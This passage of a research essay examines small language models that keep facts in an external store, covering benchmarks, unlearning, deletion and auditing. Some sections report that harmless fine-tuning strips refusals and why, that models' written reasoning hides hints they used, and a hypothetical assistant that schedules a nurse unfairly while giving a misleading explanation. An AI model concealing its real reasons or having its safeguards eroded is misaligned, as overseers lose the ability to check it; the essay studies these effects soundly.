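*HRM-Text* comes closer to testing the learning stage. Its model has a billion weights, the number Karpathy gave, and was trained from scratch on 40 billion unique tokens, some of them repeated. The training data consisted only of instructions paired with responses, with no ordinary web text, and the training objective covered only the responses. The network also runs its layers repeatedly before producing each word, which takes about four times the computation of a single pass.

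The table compares it with four of the six open models in the paper. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 7 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |
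| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |

HRM-Text beat all six models on both mathematics tests and trailed three of them on MMLU. That is roughly what one would expect if reasoning needs less reading than factual knowledge does. But the training material was full of mathematics exercises, so the model had a lot of practice at the kind of problem on which it did best. (The researchers checked for leaked test questions and found no significant effect on the mathematics scores.)

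The model also stores some factual knowledge. It scored above the 25 that guessing would give on MMLU, and its training collection included rewritten Wikipedia articles. But MMLU is an imperfect measure of stored facts, because a model can score higher by making better use of the same training material. When the researchers changed the objective, attention pattern and architecture of an ordinary model with a billion weights but kept the training collection the same, its GSM8K score rose from 48.4 to 84.5 and its MMLU score from 40.6 to 60.7.

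### Fast answers and slow answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in 15 models. They asked each multiple-choice question twice. In the fast condition the model had to reply with a single letter, and in the slow condition it reasoned at length first. They then defined

knowledge = accuracy when fast

reasoning = accuracy when slow − accuracy when fast

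On MMLU, Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights scored 53.9% when fast and those with 32 billion scored 79.5%, a gain in "knowledge" of 25.6 points. "Reasoning" rose by only 5.4 points, from −3.9 to 1.5. The researchers conclude in their abstract and results that scale improves both, and knowledge more. (Their closing section has it the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

This would support Karpathy's view, since it suggests that a small core loses mostly facts. But the measurement is indirect, because fast answers can involve reasoning as well as recall. One sample question asks how many ways a department can assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two each. The fast answer was correct, and the model is unlikely to have memorised it. A network can do some calculation before it writes its first word, and it can rule out implausible options. Slow answers also mix the two, because writing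 out the steps may help the model recall a fact it would otherwise have missed.

The subtraction also puts large models at a disadvantage. Llama with 70 billion weights already scored 81.1% when it answered fast, so reasoning could add at most 18.9 points, while the version with 1 billion weights scored 35.1% and could gain up to 64.9. A large model could therefore reason much better than a small one and still gain fewer points.

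Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, object that such prompts change how a model normally works. They treat knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum and look at activity inside unmodified models. They found systematic differences between tasks that lean towards knowledge and tasks that lean towards reasoning, but they don't claim to have found separate parts of the model that cause these differences.

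One result from Yang and colleagues doesn't depend on the subtraction. When the smallest Llama reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 52.6% of the questions it had answered correctly when responding quickly, compared with 7.2% for the largest. Small models of that generation often replaced correct answers with wrong ones when they reasoned at length, and it isn't clear that an external store would have helped.

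### How small can the core be?

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of what small networks miss. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility,

u = π λ

where π is how often a task appears in training and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. A small network fills up with features for common tasks. It picks up something from a rare example, but training on common tasks overwrites it before the next rare example arrives. The researchers then mixed invented tasks into ordinary text and trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. Only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

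In the simplified setting, the small networks could learn each task but lost it when other tasks took up the space. That supports Karpathy's plan to clean up the data, since removing trivia would leave more room for rare skills. It also means a small core may lack anything rare that its developers didn't think to include more often.

The best small models of 2026 are much stronger than this history might suggest. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model, with 27 billion weights, scored one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. Qwen 3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B lead their size class in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Among models with at most 4 billion weights, which are closer to Karpathy's estimate, K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B lead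 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*.

As models get smaller, their factual recall seems to fall more than their general ability does. BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, a secondary source, gives scores on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Small models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families scored −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. Small models like these are the natural candidates for an external store of facts, provided they can use one.

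### What a small model gains from looking things up

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well small models use outside information. They took failed attempts at mathematics and science problems, cut each one off partway, and had the model continue many times from the same point. In some runs they added a prompt to double-check, in others a relevant hint that did not give away the answer, and in others a hint from an unrelated problem.

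On problems the model never solved by itself, double-checking helped a little and the relevant hint helped much more. These failures were more common in science than in mathematics, which fits science's greater need for specific facts. Small models lacked knowledge more often than larger ones and also made worse use of the hints.

The researchers then collected 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved at most a quarter of the time. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

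| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 21.2% |
| Trained to search documents | 25.8% |
| One question to a stronger model before starting | 34.1% |
| Trained to reason first and question stronger models when stuck | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 41.6% |

Document search is the closest of these to an external store, and it added less than 5 points. The 46.0% is impressive but weak evidence that a store of facts would help. The stronger models never saw the original problem, but they could reason about the question they received, which a table of drug interactions can't do.

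A model may answer incorrectly even when the answer is in its context. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) tested whether models could read a story and name a relation that followed from it. Given the correct relation as a hint, Llama 3.2 3B still answered correctly only 62.8% of the time. It had no special training for the task, and better training would probably help.

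### Facts, background and concepts

"Knowledge" in these experiments covers at least three things: facts a model can look up, such as a date or a dose; background it needs to know what to look up; and concepts it needs to understand what the lookup returns. The case for an external store is strongest for the facts.

Suppose a man who has just started taking simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks the hospital's assistant whether he can keep having eggs, toast and grapefruit juice for breakfast. The pharmacy's table correctly records that grapefruit can raise simvastatin levels in the blood, which makes muscle damage more likely.

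If a core has learned that some foods change how the body breaks down drugs, it looks up each food together with simvastatin, finds the entry and warns him about the juice.

A core without that background can reason only from the drug's purpose. It looks up the cholesterol in eggs, toast and grapefruit juice, correctly concludes that only the eggs contain any, and advises him to eat fewer eggs and drink more juice instead. The pharmacist can't fix this by correcting the table, because its figures are already accurate.

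The core needs concepts to interpret the entry it retrieves. If the entry reads "increases simvastatin exposure", the core needs the concept of exposure as the amount of the drug that reaches the blood. Without it, the core might tell the man not to let the tablets touch the juice.

A developer could have software check every food in every message against the table, but that would catch only the dangers the developer had anticipated. The store could also hold some background, such as a list of things to check before advising someone about a new drug, but the core would need enough background of its own to retrieve that list. Working on the problem first seems to help a model identify what information it lacks. Lee and colleagues found that models did better when they asked a stronger model one question partway through a problem than when they asked it at the start, and the gap grew as the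 problems got harder.

The Goodfire experiment gives some reason to think that a model can lose rare facts and keep common background knowledge. The edited model did well on a test of common sense, and its knowledge of the most common facts was nearly intact. So Karpathy's "basic curriculum" may be feasible, but it would have to include much more than grammar and logic.

### Background for ethical judgement

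Suppose another man asks the assistant when his wife's next appointment is, so that he can drive her there. The core's values include her safety and her privacy, but it can recognize that either might be at risk only if it has also learned that some people monitor their partners, that a medical appointment may be a rare chance for her to speak to someone alone, and that hospitals restrict what they tell relatives for reasons like these. Without this background, a core with good values would look up the correct time and tell him, because it would have no reason to look for anything else.

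A rule in the store against giving appointment times to relatives would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a mother when to bring in her four-year-old, unless someone had written an exception. The core needs to understand what the rule is for. Concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and judge an act, are even harder to move into the store.

None of these experiments measured moral judgement. The nearest evidence is Yang and colleagues' breakdown by subject. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning at length raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and 1.8 in philosophy, and lowered it by 0.9 in law, 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. These are exam questions, and the method has the problems described above. Still, reasoning at length helped little on questions about people and institutions, probably because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge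 can't derive it.

A small core may be especially likely to miss unusual harms. If Huang and colleagues are right, a small network tends to lose what is both rare and complex in its training text, and the way a particular kind of fraud or coercion works is often both. Developers can add more examples to the training text, but only of harms they have thought of.

Some of this background also goes out of date. Privacy laws and hospital rules change, and fraudsters find new methods. The details can go in the store, but the core needs at least an outline of them in its weights to retrieve them when they are relevant. An operator can't update that outline by editing the store.

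## Does an external store make facts easy to correct and to delete?

To change a fact held in a model's weights, a developer has to change the weights themselves, most simply by fine-tuning on examples that contain the new fact. Knowledge editing is more targeted. An engineer finds the weights that seem to matter most for one fact and calculates a small change to them, so that the model completes "The pharmacy closes at" with a different time. Training-based unlearning lowers the probability of answers the developer wants to remove.

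All three methods change weights that the model also uses for other things, so they can damage neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning can also damage the model's safety training.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

The best-known evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of replies rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The Llama run used the officially recommended settings, and more aggressive settings generally led to more harmful replies.

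The problem has persisted in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 harmless examples, the models gave substantive help with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who checked only the model's knowledge could easily miss the change. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in three audio models, where training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

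Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen training examples did about as much damage as the few unusual ones earlier researchers had blamed for pulling the weights against the safety training, so filtering out the unusual ones would not be enough. They think the weak point is in the last layers of the network, which turn an internal signal about a harmful request into a refusal. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. That would fit another result from Guo and colleagues, who halved harmful compliance without retraining by starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase.

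The damage is reversible. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and a developer could add some to every factual update. But the developer would have to retest the model's safety after each one, and refusals are probably the easiest part of its values to test. A small shift in how a medical assistant weighs a patient's wishes against a risk could go unnoticed for months.

This is the strongest argument for leaving the weights alone. If the pharmacy changes only its table, the weights that produce the assistant's refusals stay the same. The experiments exaggerate the danger of a single correction, because they used general instructions and many weight updates. A careful edit to one fact might do no measurable harm. A core with an external store also needs some fine-tuning, to make it an assistant and perhaps to teach it lookups. But its developers can fine-tune it once and test the result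 thoroughly, whereas a hospital that keeps its facts in the weights has to fine-tune every month.

### How to measure forgetting

To judge whether a model has forgotten something, researchers need to know how it would behave if it had never learned it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *TOFU* by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also fine-tuned a second copy, the retain model, on only the authors to be kept, to show what perfect forgetting would look like. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

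One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction. TOFU compares the probability the model gives to a reworded version of that answer with the probabilities it gives to five wrong ones, such as romance:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for the length of each answer. A low ratio suggests that the model knows the fact. A model that has never heard of Montenegro won't have a ratio of exactly 1 on every question, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than others. TOFU therefore looks at the ratios for all the questions about the authors to be forgotten. F_U(x) is the share of those questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) is the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the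 largest gap between them,

D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass. For a model that had learned all 200 authors and forgotten none, the test on 20 authors gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

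A pass means only that the test detected no clear difference. Two authors provide only 40 questions, so the test could miss a moderate difference. A model that writes gibberish can also pass, because it assigns similarly tiny probabilities to correct and incorrect answers. TOFU therefore also measures model utility, which combines several scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

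The first methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. One was gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answers less likely. No method passed the test for forgetting two invented authors, and when there were more authors to forget, the models that reached a high forget quality were unusable. One unlearned model, asked about an author's future plans, wrote "running running running". In one example that the researchers examined closely, the damage was worst for the other invented authors and smaller for real ones, and general facts were hardly affected.

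### Unlearning by training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explained why gradient ascent ruins models. It pushes as hard on an answer the model has already forgotten as on one it still remembers, and there is no limit to how far it can go. Their method, NPO, pushes less as the answer becomes less likely. It minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), with r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

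Here y is the answer to forget and x is the question. π_θ is the probability the model now gives to the answer, and π_ref is the probability it gave before unlearning. Each training step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start r is 1, so W is also 1 and the two methods behave identically. With β at 0.1, W falls to 0.4 when the answer is a million times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is 10²⁰ times less likely. (That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.)

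When the model had to forget 10 authors, only versions of NPO passed. When it had to forget 20, the only method that both passed and kept most of the model's utility was NPO combined with further training on the authors to be kept. After some tuning, this combination could even forget 90% of the authors. Other methods have also done well. For example, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors.

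*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Zhang and colleagues show that their model gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors. This counts as success on TOFU, because a model that had never seen the authors would also make something up. A hospital, however, would rather its assistant admitted that it did not know.

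### Deleting entries from the store

With an external store, unlearning can be as simple as deleting entries. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They first used annotated Wikipedia text to teach it to make lookups, then fine-tuned it on TOFU questions that GPT-4o had annotated. The same annotations supplied the database. To make the system forget 10 authors, they deleted those authors' entries. The system passed the forgetting test with no loss of utility, while NPO reduced the utility of their comparison model.

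*Co-LMLM* reports the same result for its web-trained model with 360 million weights, after the researchers added the invented authors to its Wikipedia store. In both experiments, NPO also damaged the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to keep. Deletion required neither further training nor a set of examples to preserve.

The comparison with NPO is less exact than it looks in the graphs. Two of the three measures behind the utility score depend on the probabilities a model gives to reference answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not directly comparable between annotated and plain text. The third measure, word overlap with the correct answer, is comparable, and deletion also did better than NPO on it. The forgetting test is less of a concern because it compares each system with its own retain model.

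TOFU also makes deletion unusually easy. The invented authors appeared only in the fine-tuning data, which held a few thousand questions, and the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained all the relevant facts. A real person's details may appear throughout the pre-training text in many different wordings. The annotator will miss some of them, and those may end up in the weights. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out facts learned in pre-training, and they describe finding the data to forget as a major challenge in its own right.

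Finding every copy in the store can be difficult too. Co-LMLM's store has an entry for each marked mention of a fact, so a well-known fact may have hundreds of entries. If an operator deletes only the closest match, the next search may return another copy. Each entry is linked to its source document, so it is easy to remove everything from a particular book, but removing one fact from every document requires a search by meaning. LMLM's database has fewer duplicates, but information about a person can appear in someone else's row. A request to delete information about Napoleon's mother, for example, would have to include a row filed under Napoleon.

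### How much is still in the weights?

If the weights contained none of the stored facts, a model with its store switched off could only guess. Both research teams tested this. In *Co-LMLM*, the researchers blocked the markers that start a lookup, so the model had to write its answers in plain text. The table compares the results for the 360-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia with those for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

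| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM, store on | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

A large drop between the last two columns shows that a system relies on its store, but it is weak evidence of what the system's weights contain. *Co-LMLM* takes the drop as evidence that factual knowledge has moved from the weights to the store. But the ordinary web-trained model in the same paper shows a similar drop on TriviaQA, from 42.5 with RAG to 18.6 without it, and nobody tried to keep facts out of that model's weights.

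A better comparison is between the first and last columns. If training had kept the facts out of the weights, Co-LMLM with its store off should do much worse than the ordinary model. It does much worse on T-REx, which is the best evidence here that the method works. On TriviaQA it scores only 1.5 points lower, though the gap is wider for the web-trained pair (9.2 against 18.6). On FactScore, Co-LMLM with its store off does considerably better than the ordinary model.

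LMLM's results are similarly mixed. With its database off, the largest model scored 38.5 on T-REx, against 52.0 for its ordinary counterpart, but the two were close on FactScore, at 12.8 and 14.0. The smallest LMLM scored higher than its counterpart on FactScore, 14.9 to 10.7.

The FactScore results might reflect residual knowledge, or the model might just be making safer claims, which would raise its score because FactScore measures the percentage of claims that are correct. A biography that said only that Ko Itakura was Japanese and played football would score very well, and a model could guess his nationality from his name. Guessing also helps on PopQA, where some questions ask for a person's occupation or religion. The ordinary model can guess too, so the difference between the two models' scores is more informative than either score alone.

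The test could also underestimate residual knowledge. In training, a lookup normally came before a fact of this kind, so blocking lookups puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it may not produce facts that are in its weights. A stricter test would briefly train the model to answer without lookups on one set of facts, then test it on others. If its scores on the others rose sharply, those facts were already in the weights. Neither team tried this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights and that the field needs better tests for it.

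### Correcting one entry can leave others out of date

Zhao and colleagues expect editing a fact to be as simple as updating the database, but both teams tested only deletion. A correction can be harder because other entries may depend on the old fact.

Suppose the hospital's table lists a new antibiotic as having no effect on the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Researchers then discover that the antibiotic strongly blocks this enzyme, which would let simvastatin build up in the blood, so the pharmacist corrects the entry.

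| Entry | After the correction | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic: effect on the enzyme | Strong inhibitor | Strong inhibitor |
| New antibiotic taken with simvastatin | No known interaction | Do not combine |
| Substitute for an older antibiotic in patients on simvastatin | New antibiotic | A different antibiotic |

A man who takes simvastatin asks whether he can start the new antibiotic. The core looks up the two drugs together, finds no known interaction and tells him to go ahead. It never retrieves the corrected entry. If it had also looked up the enzyme, it could have noticed the conflict and warned him, but the direct answer gave it no reason to look further.

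Editing the weights can cause the same problem, and the pharmacist then has no list of entries to check. With a store, she can search for the antibiotic's name and find both outdated rows. She could still miss a note that the hospital's standard treatment for chest infections is safe with simvastatin, if the note does not name the antibiotic. It would be more reliable to record which entries each conclusion depends on, as a spreadsheet formula refers to other cells. Changing the enzyme entry would then flag every entry that depends on it for review.

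The published systems don't have links of this kind. In LMLM's sample outputs, for example, the date of Ko Itakura's first match for Japan and the name of the opponent come from separate entries. If an editor changed the date to that of another match, the old opponent's name would remain.

### When the store and the weights disagree

Even if the pharmacist corrects every entry, the core may still have the old fact in its weights. The model tends to favor the store's version because it is trained to copy what a lookup returns. In the *Co-LMLM* error analysis, the model almost always used a correct answer once it had retrieved it, but those questions were about obscure things, so the weights probably held little that conflicted with the store. Neither team reports the harder test of replacing a famous fact with a false one and seeing which version the model gives.

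There is some evidence that a model doesn't always copy what the database returns. In one of LMLM's sample outputs, the model looked up the competition in which Itakura first played for Japan. The database returned "Uruguay", but the model wrote "2019 Copa América", which was more sensible because Uruguay is not a competition. But a model that can ignore an entry because it doesn't fit could also ignore a correct one, particularly a newly corrected entry, which may contradict its training data.

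A core may also never look up the corrected entry. If the annotation missed a fact, the core may have memorised it without learning to look it up. A core trained on text from before September 2022 could have learned this way that Elizabeth II was the British monarch. The operator can add an entry for Charles III, but the core may still answer "Elizabeth II" from its weights. Forcing a lookup before every answer would help, though in *Co-LMLM* this also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

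### Deleted facts can return

Co-LMLM answers from its weights when a search fails, so after an entry is deleted, the model can still draw on any knowledge of the fact that remains there. LMLM's "unknown" is safer, but the model may still fill the gap itself. Either system could also return another entry that is similar enough. For example, if Napoleon's birthplace were deleted, a search might find the birthplace of his son, who was also called Napoleon, and the model would say the emperor was born in Paris.

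A core that reasons well can also work out a deleted fact from others. Suppose an operator deletes the row that lists Letizia as Napoleon's mother. If the store still lists Joseph as Napoleon's full brother and Letizia as Joseph's mother, the core can infer the answer in one step. To prevent this, the operator would also have to delete one of those facts about Joseph, which nobody asked to have removed. The better the core reasons, the more the operator has to delete. TOFU is a poor test of this because each of its questions covers only one author.

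Web search is an even simpler way to recover facts that the operator has deleted. Altman's ideal model would have access to every tool imaginable, which would include a search engine. Suppose a woman asks the hospital to erase the record that it treated her after a car crash, and the hospital deletes it from the store. If a local newspaper covered the crash, an assistant with web access can find the article and repeat the story to anyone who asks.

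Whether this matters depends on why the operator deleted the fact. A privacy request may require only that the hospital delete its own copy, which it has done. If the operator wanted to keep the information from users, as with dangerous instructions, deletion achieves little while the core can search the web. The hospital could filter the search results, but it would then need a record of what to block, and that record would contain some of the information the woman asked it to erase.

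## What could an auditor see in such a system?

The hospital's assistant can still repeat the newspaper story about the car crash if it finds the story, but its search software can record which article it opened. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks how the system behaves, can then see where the story came from.

The LessWrong essay that proposed a "pure reasoner" bases its hopes for safety on records of what the core looks up. A core with few facts in its weights has to fetch the ones it needs as readable text, which shows what it is recalling and gives a clue to what it is thinking about. Many models already write out a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering, but it can leave out whatever really led to the answer. According to the essay, lookups are much harder to fake, because a model needs the facts to do a task even if it writes a misleading explanation of how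 it did it.

Auditors have good reason to distrust a model's written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. In the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Suppose a manager asks the hospital's assistant to draw up the nurses' rota for December, and it gives one nurse every night shift over Christmas. The assistant explains that it considered holiday requests and qualifications, but the log of its lookups also includes "nurses who filed a complaint this year", a list with her name on it. An auditor who read only the explanation would have had no reason to ask about complaints.

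The essay assumes a core that depends completely on outside facts, but existing systems still answer some questions with the store switched off. Even with a core that met this assumption, the auditor would need to know what the store contains and trace each lookup, including the query, the result and how the core used it.

### Reading the store

Each row in LMLM's database is a complete statement, such as "Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio". An auditor can check the row against an encyclopedia without knowing where it came from.

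An entry in *Co-LMLM* is harder to read by itself because its text is just a few words copied from a source document, such as "1920" or "monthly" in the published examples. An auditor can't tell whether "1920" is correct without knowing what it refers to, so they have to follow the entry's link to its document.

The size of these databases is a bigger obstacle for auditors than the wording of their entries. Someone reading one entry per second nonstop would need 21 months for LMLM's original database, almost eight years for Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store and 70 years for the store that includes web pages. Auditors therefore have to take samples or search for something specific.

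An auditor can estimate how common a problem is by checking a sample. When Claude Opus 5 checked Co-LMLM's annotations, about 11% either did not mark a real fact or repeated one already marked in the same document, so a store built this way contains a lot of clutter. But a sample would almost certainly miss a single planted falsehood. If the Wikipedia store had one false entry, a random sample of 10,000 entries would have a 1 in 24,000 chance of including it.

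The hospital's table of drug interactions is much easier to audit, because it is small enough for a pharmacist to proofread and she knows what the entries should say.

### Following a lookup

LMLM writes its queries in words. When it searched for the year Ko Itakura joined his club, anyone reading the log could tell that the query was sensible and the database had returned the wrong thing.

Co-LMLM's queries are lists of numbers, so a log contains only the time of each search and the text that came back. This is often enough to find out what went wrong. The researchers used such records to sort the 45 errors in their sample of PopQA questions, most of which were wrong retrievals. In another error, the model was asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*. It looked up the film's year, genre and director, Lloyd Ingraham, but never searched for the screenwriter. When the researchers forced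 a lookup before the answer, the model retrieved the right name, Luther Reed. Forcing a lookup fixed 6 of the 12 errors of this kind. An engineer could conclude that the model needs to get better at deciding when to search, even if its store is complete.

Other cases are harder to diagnose. When asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura, and then details of a photographic magazine published in Québec. The query may have represented "the director of *The Photo*" and the search failed to match it to the right entry, or the query may have represented something vaguer about photography. The director's name may also have been missing from the store, which the researchers could not always check. If the query had been written in words, they could have told the first two explanations apart by reading it.

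An auditor might be able to translate a query's numbers roughly into words. Training pulls each query towards the vector of a written question, so software could compare a query with the vectors of many written questions and display the closest one. The translation would be least reliable for unusual queries, which are the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

Alternatively, the model can write its queries in readable text. The variant that does this did far worse on SimpleQA Verified, but on PopQA it scored 43.2%, against 50.6% for Co-LMLM. A hospital that mostly looks up pairs of drugs by name may find readable queries worth the lower scores.

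### Did the model use what it looked up?

A log can show that a fact was in the model's context when it answered, but this doesn't establish that the fact affected the answer. Research on citations gives some idea of how often a fact is present without affecting the answer.

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. Only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. These were early products, but even a perfect score would have shown only that the cited pages agreed with the answers.

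A model can also answer from its weights and then cite a page that happens to agree. Jonas Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalization in their 2024 paper *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. If a hospital corrected the page behind such a citation, the assistant might keep giving the old answer.

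A core trained to copy what it retrieves should be easier to audit. In Co-LMLM's outputs, the retrieved text usually reappears in the model's own sentence right after the lookup, so an auditor can see the model using it.

That works for questions with short answers. But no sentence in the rota copies the complaints list, so the auditor can't tell from reading the rota whether the list mattered. She could remove the nurse's complaint from the store and run the request another 20 times. If the nurse's night shifts disappear in most of those runs, the complaint probably caused them. If nothing changes, the complaint may have been irrelevant, or the assistant may have had a second reason that was enough on its own.

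This kind of test is an advantage of an external store because the two runs use the same core and differ only in the missing entry.

### Memories made of learned numbers

Some of the largest experiments on separate memory use stores that nobody can read. These stores hold numbers learned during training, like the core's weights, and are separate only because they are in an identifiable place.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three layers of a network with a large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both of them learned vectors. When the network processes a word, it compares its own internal vector q with all the keys, picks the few slots that match best and blends their values:

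y = Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value in slot i, and sᵢ is a weight that is larger when that slot's key is more similar to q. A model with 1.3 billion parameters in its core and 128 billion in memory came close to Llama 2 7B on factual questions, although Llama was trained with ten times as much computation. An auditor can record which slots the network used, but the slots have no labels. An engineer can change the numbers in a slot, but would first have to work out which facts depend on it.

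Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, makes the request readable. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use the last two or three tokens of the text to look up rows in a table. After "Alexander the Great", a fixed formula turns the phrase into row numbers, and software fetches the learned vectors in those rows. The network then decides how much of the result to let in:

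g = σ(h · k / √d)

The vector h represents the context so far, k is computed from the retrieved rows, and d is the length of the vectors. The function σ turns the result into g, a number between 0 and 1. When the retrieved material doesn't fit the context, g is close to 0 and the network ignores most of the material.

The researchers coloured sample sentences by the size of g. It was high at the end of names such as "the Milky Way", but also at the end of stock phrases such as "By the way". An auditor could therefore see that the model had recognised Alexander the Great, but not which facts about him it had retrieved, if any. The pictures also make g look more regular than it is. The model computes eight values of g for every token, and the researchers showed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases, because some of the others had no clear pattern.

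Switching Engram off left the model with 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table stores most of the model's knowledge. Another explanation is that the table mainly helps the network recognise names. They note that an ordinary network needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. If a network relied on the table for this step, switching the table off might prevent it from using facts about her that were still in its weights. The table also does more than store facts. Replacing some of a model's other weights with an Engram table, while keeping its total size the same, raised its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, by 5.0 points, but raised its TriviaQA score by only 1.9.

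EngramEdit can change individual facts in such a table, but its user would still have to test the model afterwards, because different phrases can share a row.

Memory Decoder puts the memory in a second language model. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, train it to imitate a search like kNN-LM's over a huge collection of text. After training, it no longer needs the collection. The core and the memory both read the same context, and the system mixes their predictions for the next word:

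p = (1 − α) p_core + α p_memory

Adding a memory with 6.9 billion weights to a core with 410 million raised the core's average score on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34. An ordinary model with 12 billion weights scored slightly lower than that. An operator can swap a whole memory, such as one trained on law, for one trained on biology, but has to change the memory's weights to correct a single fact.

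An auditor can compare the probabilities that the core and the memory give each word. In a paragraph about the television series *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, the memory gave many of the names and details higher probabilities than the core did. This suggests which words came from memory, but doesn't identify the source documents. The memory also reproduces its training text more readily than a model trained on the same text in the ordinary way. Given the start of a training example from biology, it wrote the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. Wei and colleagues present this as better traceability to the training data, but the same behavior would leak private information if the data included patients' records.

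Mixing predictions also gives the memory some control over what the system says. Suppose the core gives a 90% probability to starting the reply with a refusal, the memory gives 10%, and α is 0.5. The combined probability is 50%. An operator who swapped the memory to update the system's knowledge of chemistry could therefore alter how often it refuses without changing the core.

### Switching off one source

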